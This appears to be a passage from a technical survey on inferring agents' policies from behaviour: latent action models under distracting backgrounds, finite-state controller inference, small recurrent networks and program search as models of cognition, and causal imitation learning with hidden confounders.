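Real videos contain passers-by, shadows and camera shake, so much of what changes between frames is unrelated to the agent. *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?* (Zhang, Pearce and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem with a version of the method simple enough to solve exactly. All the networks are linear, and each new observation is the old one plus a change caused by the agent and a change caused by everything else.

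If neither change is correlated with the old observation, training is equivalent to principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. The code therefore records the largest changes, whatever causes them. Suppose a camera in the hall films the door. The door's movements change the picture with variance 1 in one direction, and passers-by change it with variance 4 in an unrelated direction. A code with room for one number leaves an error of 4 if it records the door and 1 if it records the passers-by, so training produces a code for the passers-by.

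In simulations with eight-dimensional actions, Zhang and colleagues found that random noise spread evenly over the observation did little harm, even with a standard deviation half that of the agent's effects. Structured disturbances, such as another agent's movements, did more harm. The codes captured the agent first when the disturbance's standard deviation was half that of the agent's effects, but when it was twice as large, they captured the disturbance first, and no choice of code size kept it out.

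Predictable behaviour also weakened the codes. The forward model learned the predictable part of the policy, which left only the random part for the code to capture. This agrees with Lachapelle's deterministic case. It is a problem because demonstrations usually come from experts, whose actions tend to follow closely from what they see. Zhang and colleagues recommend including more exploratory behaviour in the data.

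*Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (Lee, Cho et al., 2026) proves that the contamination is unavoidable in a linear model if the surroundings vary in every direction of the observation space. The code is the forward model's only source of information about the new surroundings, so the best-fitting code always includes that information.

They also tested a nonlinear model on real footage of robot arms, using altered copies in which a different robot makes the same movement. They gave the inverse model an original frame followed by a later frame that showed the other robot. The forward model then drew something close to the other robot, whereas a code that described only the movement would have made it draw the original robot in its new position. The code had therefore carried over part of the later picture. Similarity to the correct frame fell by 7.3 decibels, while similarity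 to the frame with the other robot was only 1.9 decibels below the model's normal level for that robot.

### Repairs for moving backgrounds

Researchers often measure this problem on the Distracting Control Suite, in which simulated bodies run, hop or walk in front of unrelated videos while colours and camera angles shift. In *Segment to Focus*, Fechner, Adnan and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear model to predict the real actions from LAPO's codes. Its error rose from 0.30 with plain backgrounds to 0.51 with distractions, where 1 is the error from always guessing the average action. The performance of the resulting policies fell from 24% of the expert's to 8%.

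One remedy is to use some action labels from the start and train the codes to predict the known actions as well as the next frame. *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* (2025) introduced one such method, LAOM, and found that labels help even without distractions, although all the methods it compared do well in that case. According to Fechner and colleagues, the paper also found that larger codes, altered images and comparisons over longer intervals did not remove the contamination. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, labeling 1% of the data was enough to make the codes follow the agent instead of a stronger disturbance.

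Fechner and colleagues replaced these labels with outlines of the agent. Their method, MaskLAM, uses an existing image program to mark which pixels belong to the agent, and ignores the forward model's errors on all other pixels. Describing the background in the code therefore no longer improves the training score. With distractions, the error in recovering actions fell to 0.23, and performance rose to 36% of the expert's. LAOM with 128,000 action labels had a similar error, 0.22, but reached 57%. Fechner and colleagues suspect that codes trained on real actions work better when the policy's mistakes lead it into unfamiliar situations.

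MaskLAM still needs someone to specify which object is the agent, because the videos alone don't identify it. It also assumes that the agent's effects and the distractions occupy different parts of the picture. An outline doesn't separate the agent's posture from its colour, for example. In *Learning Agent States for Latent Action Modeling*, Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026) recoloured only the agent, and MaskLAM's internal description of the frame changed by 9% of the typical distance between two random frames.

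Xie and colleagues compress each frame into a short description before looking for actions, and train the compression so that each description can be matched to its own frame among nearby frames from the same video. The description tends to keep the agent's posture because it changes from one frame to the next, while the background and the agent's colour stay much the same and help little in telling the frames apart. This method needs no labels or outlines, but it assumes that posture best distinguishes nearby frames. On the hopping task, playing the background videos 16 times faster raised the error in recovering actions from 1.14 to 1.50, compared with 3.40 for LAOM at the faster speed. These errors are on a different scale from those of Fechner and colleagues.

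Both parts of the method are necessary. On the same task at normal speed, short descriptions without frame matching had an error of 3.32, and frame matching without short descriptions had an error of 3.46, both worse than plain LAOM's 2.70.

The table shows how well policies performed in Xie and colleagues' tests when the decoder learned from only 32 labelled trajectories. Higher scores are better.

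| Method | Action labels used to learn the codes | Hopper | Cheetah | Walker | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAPO | None | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| LAOM | None | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| MaskLAM | None | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Xie and colleagues | None | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| LAOM | 32,000 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| LAOM | 128,000 | 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

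On three of the four bodies, all except the walker, the new method does about as well without labels as LAOM does with 128,000 labels. All the methods do badly on the humanoid.

Results on real robots show a similar improvement. On six sets of videos, Xie and colleagues tried to recover a robot's hand movements from the codes. Their method's error ranged from 0.12 to 0.43, compared with 0.25 to 0.73 for the existing system they built on. The same system trained with the true actions had errors of 0.06 to 0.43.

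Lee and colleagues compared several remedies on one of these datasets, again measuring error only in how the hand moved through space. The basic method had an error of 0.42. Training the codes to also predict known actions reduced it to 0.12. Using features from a pretrained image network instead of raw pixels reduced it to 0.32, and training on paired videos of the same movement in different surroundings reduced it to 0.36.

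They left out wrist rotation and the gripper because none of their models could predict either better than guessing the average would. Xie and colleagues also found these hard to recover, possibly because they change the image so little. For now, a policy inferred from video may describe where a robot moves its hand much better than when it closes its gripper.

### How many labels are needed now

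The number of action labels needed varies from case to case. In theory, one label per action is enough if the codes meet Lachapelle's three conditions. Schmidt and Jiang needed about 200 labelled transitions to get useful policies in Procgen, where the backgrounds are simple and there are only a few distinct actions.

Distractions sharply increase the number of labels needed unless the method can filter them out. On simulated robot-arm tasks with moving backgrounds, Fechner and colleagues found that MaskLAM came close to its best performance with 2,000 labels, while LAPO needed nearly a hundred times as many. On the harder Distracting Control Suite, LAPO never produced a useful policy, however many labels the decoder received. A better decoder doesn't help much when the codes it translates describe the background.

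Limiting the decoder to 32 labelled trajectories also lowered performance in Xie and colleagues' tests. When the decoder could use every available label, their method's score rose from 0.37 to 0.53 on the hopper, from 0.67 to 0.90 on the cheetah and from 0.36 to 0.81 on the walker. The humanoid score reached only 0.22, so a shortage of labels for the decoder explains only part of the poor result there.

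If labels are available while the codes are being learned, labeling a larger share of the data seems worthwhile. *LAFP* (2026), a paper on learning policies from latent actions, reports that studies consistently find that imitation improves significantly when around 10% of the data have labels. For a million transitions, that is 100,000 labels, far more than the decoder needs when the codes are already good.

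## Hidden memory and finite-state controllers

An agent's action can depend on its memory as well as its latest observation, as with the earlier doorkeeper who opens only on every second ring. Another doorkeeper remembers, from the time of a ring until the door next opens, that a caller is waiting. While a caller is waiting, this doorkeeper opens the door with probability 0.6 at each step. At other times, the doorkeeper opens it with probability 0.1, to let in air.

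If the bell rings half the time, this doorkeeper opens after 60% of rings and 22.5% of silences. A table with one row for rings and one for silences would capture both figures. But the figure for silences averages two situations, since the doorkeeper opens 60% of the time if a caller is waiting and 10% otherwise. Adding rows for the last two steps, or the last ten, would help but not fully solve the problem, because a caller may have been waiting longer.

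### Memory states

A finite-state controller can describe this doorkeeper with two memory states. Each memory state has its own action probabilities. A rule then gives the next memory state from the current one, the latest action and the new observation:

| Memory state | Probability of opening | Next state if the bell rings | Next state after opening, then silence | Next state after waiting, then silence |
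|---|---|---|---|---|
| No caller | 0.1 | Caller waiting | No caller | No caller |
| Caller waiting | 0.6 | Caller waiting | No caller | Caller waiting |

This rule is deterministic, so an observer who knows it and has a complete record can work out the memory state at every step. Suppose the doorkeeper hears a ring and waits, hears nothing and waits again, then hears nothing and opens. A caller is waiting throughout, so the agent factor is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.096.

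Other controllers choose the next memory state at random. Suppose the doorkeeper also forgets a waiting caller with probability 0.2 at each silence. The observer must then sum over the possible memory sequences, but doesn't need to list them. It is enough to keep a running total for each memory state, which is the probability of the actions so far together with the doorkeeper now being in that state. At the first silence, the totals are 0.32 for "caller waiting" and 0.08 for "no caller". At the second, they are 0.102 and 0.098, so the whole record has probability

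0.102 × 0.6 + 0.098 × 0.1 = 0.071

With K memory states, each step takes about K² multiplications, while the number of possible sequences grows K-fold.

Seeing an action doesn't necessarily reveal the memory state, even if the agent never randomises. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) gives an example of a controller with three memory states, two of which always produce the same action.

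### Different controllers with the same behaviour

An observer can never learn the names of the memory states, because renaming them does not change the controller's behaviour. The states of a 42-state controller can be labelled in 42! (about 10⁵¹) ways.

Some controllers also have more states than they need. Suppose we split "caller waiting" into "caller just rang" and "caller still waiting", and the doorkeeper opens with probability 0.6 in both. We can't tell from the doorkeeper's behavior whether there are three states or two. To find such duplicates, we first group the states that have the same action probabilities. We then split any group whose members lead to different groups after the same action and observation, and repeat until no group splits. We can merge the states that remain together.

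A controller may also contain states that the agent never enters, such as a routine for responding to fire alarms in a building that has none. The record contains no evidence about these states, as with other histories that never occur.

If the memory rule is deterministic and every state gives every action some probability, each complete policy has only one smallest controller, apart from the names of its states. Random memory transitions allow more ambiguity. An environment turns actions into observations much as a controller turns observations into actions, so a parallel result for environments shows how this ambiguity arises.

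Shaw, Manderson and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability*, construct two environments with three hidden states each. Both produce the same observations with the same probabilities, whatever the learner does. However, one of the actions leads from the second state to the first with probability 0.5 in one environment and 0.475 in the other, and renaming the states can't make the two environments the same. The learner can't detect the difference because two of the states give identical observations. Shaw and colleagues point out that a learner can predict what such an environment will do without knowing its internal structure, but can't aim for a particular one of the states that look alike.

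An observer who has inferred several possible controllers should average the controllers' forecasts, not their parameters. If two of them describe the same doorkeeper with the state names swapped, averaging the parameters gives both states a 0.35 probability of opening, which is wrong for both.

### A prior that leaves the number of states open

The observer rarely knows how many memory states an agent has. In *Bayesian Learning of Other Agents' Finite Controllers for Interactive POMDPs*, Panella and Gmytrasiewicz (2016) developed a method that infers this number along with the rest of the controller. Their candidate controllers have deterministic memory transitions and random actions, like the doorkeeper in the table. Random actions make the search easier because, with fixed actions, a single wrong prediction would reduce a controller's likelihood to zero, and a nearly correct controller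 would score no better than a completely wrong one.

Their prior on transitions uses a "stick-breaking" process. Start with a stick of length 1, break off a random fraction b₁, then break off a fraction b₂ of what remains, and so on forever. The lengths of the pieces are

v₁ = b₁

v₂ = (1 − b₁) × b₂

v₃ = (1 − b₁) × (1 − b₂) × b₃

Each piece is the probability that a transition leads to the corresponding memory state. The fractions come from a Beta(1, α) distribution. If α = 1, the pieces average 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on in length, so most transitions lead to the same few states. If α = 5, the first piece averages only 1/6, and controllers tend to be larger. There are infinitely many states, but only those the agent can reach from its starting state matter. Their number can grow as the record reveals more complicated behaviour.

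Under this prior, when the other transitions are known, a transition leads to an existing state with probability proportional to the number of other transitions that lead there, and to a new state with probability proportional to α.

The doorkeeper's controller has eight transitions, one for each combination of memory state, action and observation. One of them applies when a caller is waiting, the doorkeeper waits, and silence follows. Of the other seven, four lead to "caller waiting" and three to "no caller". With α = 1, the prior probability that this transition leads to "caller waiting" is 4/8, to "no caller" 3/8, and to a new state 1/8.

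### Searching through the controllers

The posterior has no simple formula, so Panella and Gmytrasiewicz draw samples from it with a version of Gibbs sampling, the method described earlier for hidden actions. The basic step is to pick one transition at random and draw a new destination for it, weighting each option by its prior probability and by how well the resulting controller fits the record.

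To measure the fit, the sampler works out the memory state at each step and counts the actions taken in each state. It doesn't need to guess the action probabilities, because it can average over all of them. With two actions and starting counts of one, the probability of a particular sequence of x openings and y waits in a given state is

x! × y! / (x + y + 1)!

In a typical 80 steps, the doorkeeper hears 40 rings and opens after 24 of them. A caller is waiting at ten of the 40 silences, and the doorkeeper opens at six of these and at three of the other 30. The next table compares two destinations for the transition considered above:

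| Where the transition leads | "Caller waiting": opens, waits | "No caller": opens, waits |
|---|---|---|
| To "caller waiting" | 30, 20 | 3, 27 |
| To "no caller" | 24, 16 | 9, 31 |

If the transition leads to "no caller", the doorkeeper forgets every caller at the first silence, so the controller is equivalent to the table with one row for rings and one for silences. When we apply the formula to both states and multiply the results, we find that the record is about 95 times more probable if the doorkeeper remembers. With prior odds of 4 to 3 in favor of remembering, the posterior odds are about 127 to 1.

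Evaluating a new memory state is harder because the state needs its own transitions, which may lead to further new states, and so on. The sampler can't consider every possibility, so it draws 50 sets of transitions from the prior and chooses among those.

Changing one transition at a time can also leave the sampler stuck, because sometimes several transitions must change together to improve the fit and each change alone makes it worse. Every 50th round, Panella and Gmytrasiewicz therefore try a larger move. They pick two transitions at random. If both lead to the same state, they propose splitting that state in two, and otherwise they propose merging the two destinations. For a split, a short round of sampling uses the record to divide the incoming transitions between the two new states, which makes a useful split more likely. The sampler then accepts the proposal with a probability that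 keeps the samples in proportion to the posterior.

### Filling in what the observer did not see

So far, the observer has seen the agent's actions and observations. If the observer has only indirect evidence of them, the sampler must also sample them and the hidden states of the world. This assumes that the observer knows the dynamics and how the agent's observations depend on the world.

The method can't guess each step separately, because an action affects the agent's memory and therefore its later actions. It first works backwards through the record. For each combination of world state s and memory state m, it computes B(s, m), the probability of everything the observer will see afterwards:

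B(s, m) = Σ π(a | m) × E(s′ | s, a) × P(r | s′, a) × P(o | s′, a) × B′(s′, m′)

Here r is what the observer sees next, o is what the agent observes next, m′ is the memory state that follows from m, a and o, and B′ is the value already computed for the next step. The sum runs over all actions, next world states and agent observations. At the end of the record, B is 1. The sampler then moves forward from the first step, drawing an action, a world state and an agent observation at each step. The probabilities for these draws include B′, so each draw reflects later evidence.

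The door sensor that is right 80% of the time shows why this matters. Suppose the observer hears a ring followed by silence, and the sensor reads "closed" and then "open". From the first reading alone, the probability that the doorkeeper opened after the ring is

(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.27

If the doorkeeper opened, no caller is waiting at the next step, and the chance of an "open" reading at that step is 0.26. If the doorkeeper waited, the caller is still there and the chance is 0.56. Taking these two chances into account reduces the probability that the doorkeeper opened after the ring to 0.15. The later reading is evidence about the earlier action because of what the doorkeeper remembers.

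### Recovering controllers in practice

Panella and Gmytrasiewicz tested the method on three problems in which they knew the agent's true controller. In the Tiger problem, an agent must choose between two doors, one of which hides a tiger, and can listen before opening either. Its controller has five memory states. In a three-by-four maze, the agent looks for the exit while being chased by another agent. It knows its position only when it is in one particular cell, and its controller has 42 states. In the third problem, the agent looks for a safe house on a five-by-five grid, and its controller has 36 states.

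In their first experiment, the observer saw all of the agent's actions and observations. They ran the sampler for 5,000 rounds and kept 25 controllers from the second half. To compare a learned controller with the true one, they averaged the KL divergence between the two controllers' action probabilities, giving more weight to memory states that occur more often.

For the Tiger problem, the divergence was close to zero with 64 or more steps, and the learned controllers settled at the correct number of states. The other two problems needed much longer records. On the five-by-five grid, the number of learned states eventually approached 36. In the maze, it stayed below 42 even when the learned controllers behaved almost exactly like the true one.

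More than half of the maze agent's memory states together account for less than 1% of its time. A record of 1,000 steps would therefore contain, on average, fewer than ten steps in these states. Leaving them out has little effect on the average error, but the observer may be badly wrong in the rare situations where they matter.

In the second experiment, the observer's view of the agent's behaviour was noisy. In the maze, for example, it saw the agent's position correctly 80% of the time. The observer was now the chaser, and used its 25 learned controllers to plan how to catch the agent. Panella and Gmytrasiewicz compared its reward with those of two other chasers, one that knew the agent's true controller and one that assumed the agent moved at random.

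With only 256 observations, the chaser gained about 90% of the benefit of knowing the true controller. A rough idea of where the agent is going may be enough to catch it, so the chaser's forecasts weren't necessarily 90% accurate. On all three problems, learned controllers did better than a forecast based only on how often the agent took each action. The learned controllers were usually smaller than in the first experiment, because the observer needs more data to detect a pattern through noise.

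The test simplified the observer's task. The observer knew the dynamics and the agent's observation function, and it finished learning before it started planning. The agent also never changed its controller in response to the chaser.

### When the agent's observation function is unknown

Panella had earlier tried versions of the method for an observer who sees everything except the agent's observations and memory. This observer may know how the agent's observations depend on the world, or only how many different observations there are, or neither. In the last case, the method uses a second prior of the same open-ended kind to infer from the record how many different observations to include in the model.

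The tests used a maze with a 44-state controller and three versions of the Tiger problem, in which the agent heard the tiger correctly 96%, 85% or 80% of the time. The Tiger controllers had three, five and seven states respectively, because an agent with worse hearing must listen more often and keep track of what it has heard. Panella reports good accuracy in these preliminary tests, even though not knowing the observation function greatly increases the number of candidates.

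The observer still can't fully recover what the agent perceives. A doorkeeper who can't hear the bell and one who hears it but always ignores it behave the same way, so the observer can infer from behaviour only the perceptual differences that affect the agent's actions.

### Why the search is hard

With two actions and two observations, there are 256 ways to connect two memory states and about 95 trillion ways to connect five. A method needn't check them all, but E. Mark Gold proved in 1978 that finding the smallest automaton consistent with a given set of labelled sequences is NP-hard. This means that no known method can solve every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the amount of data. A controller that never randomises is an automaton of this kind, with histories as the sequences and actions as the labels.

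The hard part is deciding which histories leave the agent in the same memory state. If two histories do, all their continuations must also match, so the observer may discover a wrong match only much later. Sampling doesn't remove this problem, because the sampler described above produces the right posterior if it runs for long enough, but nothing guarantees that 5,000 rounds are enough. Gold's result concerns the worst case for an observer who must work with the record as it is. An observer who can ask the agent questions has an easier task, as a later section explains.

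Many practical methods start with a tree containing every recorded history and merge branches that seem to have the same future. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this with a version of Alergia, a merging method from 1994, to extract a controller from a neural network's recorded behaviour. If the network's policy is equivalent to some finite-state controller, the extracted controller matches that policy in the limit of infinite data.

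The choice of statistical test affects which memory states such a method finds. In the 80-step example, the doorkeeper opens at six of the ten silences when a caller is waiting and at three of the other 30. If two branches of the tree had these counts, Alergia's original test, at the 5% level, would merge them unless their rates differed by more than 0.68. The actual difference is 0.5, so the merged model would lose the doorkeeper's memory. A chi-squared test gives a value of 10.75, above the threshold of 3.84, and keeps the branches separate. The 2026 method uses chi-squared tests for this reason, although they produce slightly larger controllers.

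*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026), which applies similar methods to records of AI agents, cites another limit that Gold proved in 1967. Some classes of automata, including finite automata, can't be learned from examples of allowed sequences alone, because the learner never sees evidence that a sequence is forbidden. A record of behaviour also lacks this evidence, since it contains only actions that the agent took. Frequencies partly make up for this. If a doorkeeper has never opened the door in 1,000 visits to a memory state, the observer can conclude that opening is rare there, but not that it is impossible.

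Running times also vary greatly between methods. *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2025) compares ways to infer automata that describe an environment instead of an agent. On a five-by-five grid, two existing methods exceeded the time limit, while the paper's new method found the correct automaton in 56.1 seconds.

### Small recurrent networks

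A recurrent neural network also updates a memory at each step, but this memory is a set of continuous numbers rather than one of several separate states. Training can therefore adjust the network gradually, without searching over transitions. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, fitted very small networks to the choices of individual animals and people.

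In one task, a monkey repeatedly chooses between two options. One gives a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%, and these probabilities swap without warning. The best choice depends on past rewards, so a policy without memory would do badly. Across this and two related tasks with monkeys, rats and mice, the networks outperformed more than 30 classical models at predicting the animals' choices. Two memory units were enough for two of the tasks, and four were enough for the third. Larger networks did no better, which suggests that the animals' behaviour depends on only a few summaries of the past.

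Ji-An and colleagues also simulated agents from known models. For these agents, the best network had the same number of memory variables as the true model and predicted the agent's choices as well as the true model did. This supports using that number to estimate how many quantities an animal keeps track of.

The networks needed between 500 and 3,000 choices per animal before they outperformed the classical models, because even one or two units have 40 to 80 adjustable parameters, compared with two to ten in a classical model. To reduce the amount of data needed, the researchers trained a large network on all the animals together, then trained a small network to match the large one's predictions for a single animal. For one representative mouse, this cut the number of choices needed from 3,000 to 350. The same approach worked for people, who had made only 150 to 200 choices each. The best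 networks for people had five to 20 units.

A network with one memory unit is also fairly easy to interpret. In a task with two options, its memory amounts to the log-odds of the next choice, and a graph can show how each reward changes them. These log-odds describe behaviour directly, so they don't depend on how the network encodes its memory.

Using a network with two units, the researchers found that when a monkey's choice went unrewarded, the value of that option drifted towards the value of the other option, rather than towards zero as in the usual models. A classical model with this one change predicted the monkey's choices almost as well as the network did.

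In *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, Binz and Schulz (2026) fitted one model, CORE, to 7,036,442 human choices from 137 experiments. CORE reads a transcript of each experiment and updates a stack of memories. Each memory stores only the part of its input that it failed to predict, and gradually forgets old content. In 47 of 62 studies, CORE predicted choices in held-out sessions better than Centaur, a large language model that was trained on human behaviour and has roughly 100,000 times as many parameters.

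These forecasts use the person's real choices up to that point, so an error at one step doesn't carry over to the next. Binz and Schulz also ran a harder test in which CORE simulated experiments on its own. Its choices reproduced 50 of 67 effects reported in the original studies. A version with only one layer of memory reproduced 22, and one without forgetting reproduced 42. CORE did worst on language and social judgment, probably because people bring outside knowledge to these tasks and CORE was trained only on transcripts of experiments.

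### Programs as models of behaviour

Other researchers use language models to write short programs that predict an agent's choices. The language model proposes changes to a program, another procedure fits the program's parameters and scores it, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) used this method to find programs that outperformed the best existing models for three species on a reward-learning task.

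*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) used the approach to compare people with language models at rock-paper-scissors. The human data included 129,087 choices by 411 people who played 300 rounds against computer opponents with exploitable habits. The evolved programs predicted people's choices about as well as a recurrent network did, and they predicted the choices of three of the four language models better than the network did.

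The researchers then examined the simplest program for each player that predicted nearly as well as the best one. The program for humans counts how often the opponent has played each move. The program for Gemini 2.5 Pro keeps separate counts depending on the opponent's previous move, so it has more memory. This would explain why Gemini won more often, but Wang and colleagues don't claim that either program describes how the player really decides. The program for humans also describes average play, which may not describe any one person well.

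A program search can also produce programs that cheat. Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, added a component that rejects programs whose predictions use the choice being predicted, depend on later events, or change when the same inputs are repeated. A second component checks for redundant parameters and prompts the language model to simplify the program.

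In one set of runs on a planning task, removing both components improved the average score from 221 to 158, where lower is better. But the scores then varied widely between runs, 17.8% of the accepted programs gave different outputs for identical inputs, and 2.5% used the choice they were supposed to predict. Using the choice can raise a program's score in the same way that a model of a doorkeeper would score well if it checked whether the door was open before forecasting. Kwon and colleagues also tested an earlier system without these components, and its final program was invalid in six of 15 runs.

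Even valid programs can explain the same choices in different ways. In the standard model of a task where the best of three options changes every 15 rounds, people learn at different speeds from good and bad outcomes. In the program that Kwon and colleagues found, people learn at a single speed but gradually forget the value of options they haven't chosen recently. This program fits better and makes the testable prediction that, after a change, people will take longer to switch to the new best option if they haven't chosen it for a long time.

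Other kinds of evidence can also change which explanation looks best. *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior* (2026) used a similar search to model 72 people who explained their reasoning aloud before each of 19 choices between gambles. When the language model was also given these explanations, it found programs that fitted better and used systematically different mechanisms from those it found using the choices alone.

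## Hidden inputs: when the agent sees what the observer does not

The observer across the street, who sees the door but can't hear the bell, has to sum over every sequence of rings and silences that the doorkeeper might have heard:

P(actions | π) = Σ P(inputs) × π(a₁ | h₁) × π(a₂ | h₂) × … × π(aₙ | hₙ)

If the bell rings half the time, independently at each step, the sum splits into one factor per step. Policy A then opens with probability

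0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

and so does policy B. Both give every sequence of n actions probability 0.5ⁿ, so they are observationally equivalent, and no amount of data changes the odds between them.

If the bell rings only one time in ten, A opens 18% of the time and B still opens half the time. An observer who knows how often the bell rings can then tell them apart. But the observer can't distinguish A from a doorkeeper who ignores the bell and opens at random 18% of the time.

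### Inputs that persist

Suppose the bell still rings half the time, but each step's input repeats the previous one with probability 0.9, as when an impatient caller keeps ringing. Under A, two consecutive actions match with probability 0.82 if the inputs are the same and 0.18 if they differ. The doorkeeper therefore repeats its last action with probability

0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.756

B repeats its last action with probability 0.5, so the record now contains some evidence. Five openings followed by five waits favour A by about 10 to 1. If A is the true policy, each step provides about 0.23 bits on average, compared with 0.53 for an observer who also hears the bell. An observer who can't hear the bell therefore typically needs about 19 steps to reach odds of 20 to 1, while one who can needs about 8.

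The observer still can't learn which input leads to which action. A doorkeeper who opens with probability 0.1 after a ring and 0.9 after silence produces the same records as A, because rings and silences are equally common and equally persistent. If rings were rarer than silences, this doorkeeper would open more often than A, and the observer could tell them apart.

### Listening or remembering

The persistent cause may also be inside the agent. Suppose a deaf doorkeeper has two moods, opens the door with probability 0.9 in one and 0.1 in the other, and changes mood with probability 0.1 at each step. This is a finite-state controller whose two memory states behave like the ring and the silence. The doorkeeper's actions have the same probabilities as A's, although the doorkeeper never responds to the bell.

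When the record contains only actions, any policy that responds to inputs can be matched by one that ignores them. The matching policy chooses each action with the probability that action has under the original policy, given only the actions before it. An agent that remembers its own actions can follow this policy without perceiving anything, and it will produce each possible record as often as the original agent does.

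The observer's conclusions therefore depend on what else it knows. Long runs of openings must come from the bell if the doorkeeper has no memory, and from memory if the rings are independent. If the observer knows neither fact, only its prior can favour one explanation over the other. A recording of the bell would show which explanation is right, because A opens after 90% of rings and the deaf doorkeeper after 50%.

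### Copying without the agent's information

If the rings are independent, an imitator that can't hear the bell could correctly learn that A opens the door half the time, and then open it at random at that rate. Its actions would look just like A's from across the street, but it would answer only half of the rings, while A answers 90%.

Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, describe drivers filmed by drones. The footage shows the positions and speeds of the cars, but not the tail light of the car in front, which the driver also uses. In a simplified version where every variable is 0 or 1, the driver always chooses the right action and earns a reward of 1. To an observer who cannot see the tail light, the driver's choices look like coin tosses in every traffic situation. An imitator that matches these frequencies exactly earns 0.5 on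 average.

The tail light is a confounder because it influences both the driver's action and the outcome. If something visible correlates with a confounder, the imitator may also learn to rely on a false cue. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) describes a learner whose images include a car's dashboard. The brake indicator is on while the driver is braking, and a driver who is braking usually continues for several steps. The learner can therefore predict braking from the indicator without using the view of the road. When it drives the car, it brakes if the indicator is already on, so it may fail to start braking for a hazard.

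### When imitation is possible at all

Zhang and colleagues worked out exactly when an imitator can match an expert's results despite missing some of the expert's inputs. Their test uses a causal diagram, which has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly influences:

1. Delete the arrows that lead out of the action. Any remaining connection between the action and the outcome comes from other variables, such as common causes.
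2. Look for a set of variables, Z, that the imitator can see before acting. Once Z is known, the action must give no further information about the outcome in the reduced diagram.
3. If such a set exists, the imitator can match the expert's distribution of outcomes by copying the probability of each action given Z.

Zhang and colleagues call this the π-backdoor criterion and prove that it is sufficient and necessary. If no suitable set exists, no method can guarantee imitation for every system that fits the diagram. Imitation fails in their driving example because the tail light, which the imitator can't see, connects the action to the outcome. If the light influenced the driver but not the outcome, the visible traffic would be enough. The imitator would still often choose differently from the driver, but its results would be equally good on average.

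The test doesn't require the imitator to see the reward or know how well any other policy would do. If the imitator sees everything that influences the expert's action, imitation is always possible. When some of these influences are hidden, the diagram alone may not guarantee that imitation is possible, even though the actual probabilities permit it. Zhang and colleagues give a method for finding some of these cases.

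*Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (2023) shows that finding Z requires testing only one set, which contains all the available inputs that directly or indirectly influence the action or the outcome. If that set fails, every other set does too. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) extends the criterion to agents that take several actions and proves that it is still necessary.

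The criterion can also exclude some of the imitator's observations. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026), a simulated walking robot learns to cross a maze. It has a compass, but the wind affects the reading. The sequential criterion keeps the robot's position, joint angles and velocities as inputs and drops the compass, so changes in the wind don't distort the learned policy's inputs.

If the agent is still present, its intended choice can stand in for the hidden input. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) describes a casino with two machines, where a hidden influence affects both a player's first inclination and the payouts. Players who follow their inclination win 15% of the time, and those who play the other machine win 45% of the time. A helper who doesn't know the hidden influence can triple a player's chance of winning by asking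 which machine the player was about to choose and recommending the other.

### A learner that takes its own actions as evidence

An observer who knows that the doorkeeper follows A, and that the rings persist as above, can infer from the doorkeeper's actions whether the bell rang. The probability that it rang at the latest step is 0.9 after one opening and 0.985 after three openings in a row.

Now suppose an imitator takes over the door and uses this model, still unable to hear the bell. It opens the door once by chance, treats its own action as if the doorkeeper had taken it, and becomes 90% sure that the bell rang. This makes it likely to open the door again, which makes it even more sure, although the true probability is still 0.5.

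*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) calls this self-delusion. In its simplest example, a prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the other box contains a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on the expert's behaviour learns that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize. If the model then picks a box itself, it predicts with certainty that the box contains the prize, although the real chance is one half.

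The solution is to treat the learner's own actions as interventions, meaning that the learner set them without knowing the hidden variable. Let θ be the hidden variable, a an action and o the observation that follows. An observer watching the expert should update its beliefs by

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

while a learner that chose the action itself should use

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

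The second formula leaves out P(a | θ), the probability that an expert who knew θ would have taken that action. The learner can still learn from the effects of its action, but not from its choice of that action. Cohen and colleagues' cautious imitator follows the same rule.

Ortega and colleagues compared the two updates on a choice among five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. If a learner counts its own choice as evidence, playing a machine multiplies the odds that it is the best one, relative to any other, by 0.6 / 0.1 = 6. A failure to pay should divide these odds by 3, but together the two factors double them, so the learner becomes more confident in a machine every time it loses on it.

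In two of three sample runs of 20 rounds, the learner that counted its own choices as evidence mostly played the wrong machine. The learner that treated them as interventions tried more machines early on, and in all three runs it played the best one in at least four of the last five rounds. This learner in effect draws a value of θ from its posterior and does what the expert would do if that value were true. Under broad conditions, its behaviour converges to the expert's.

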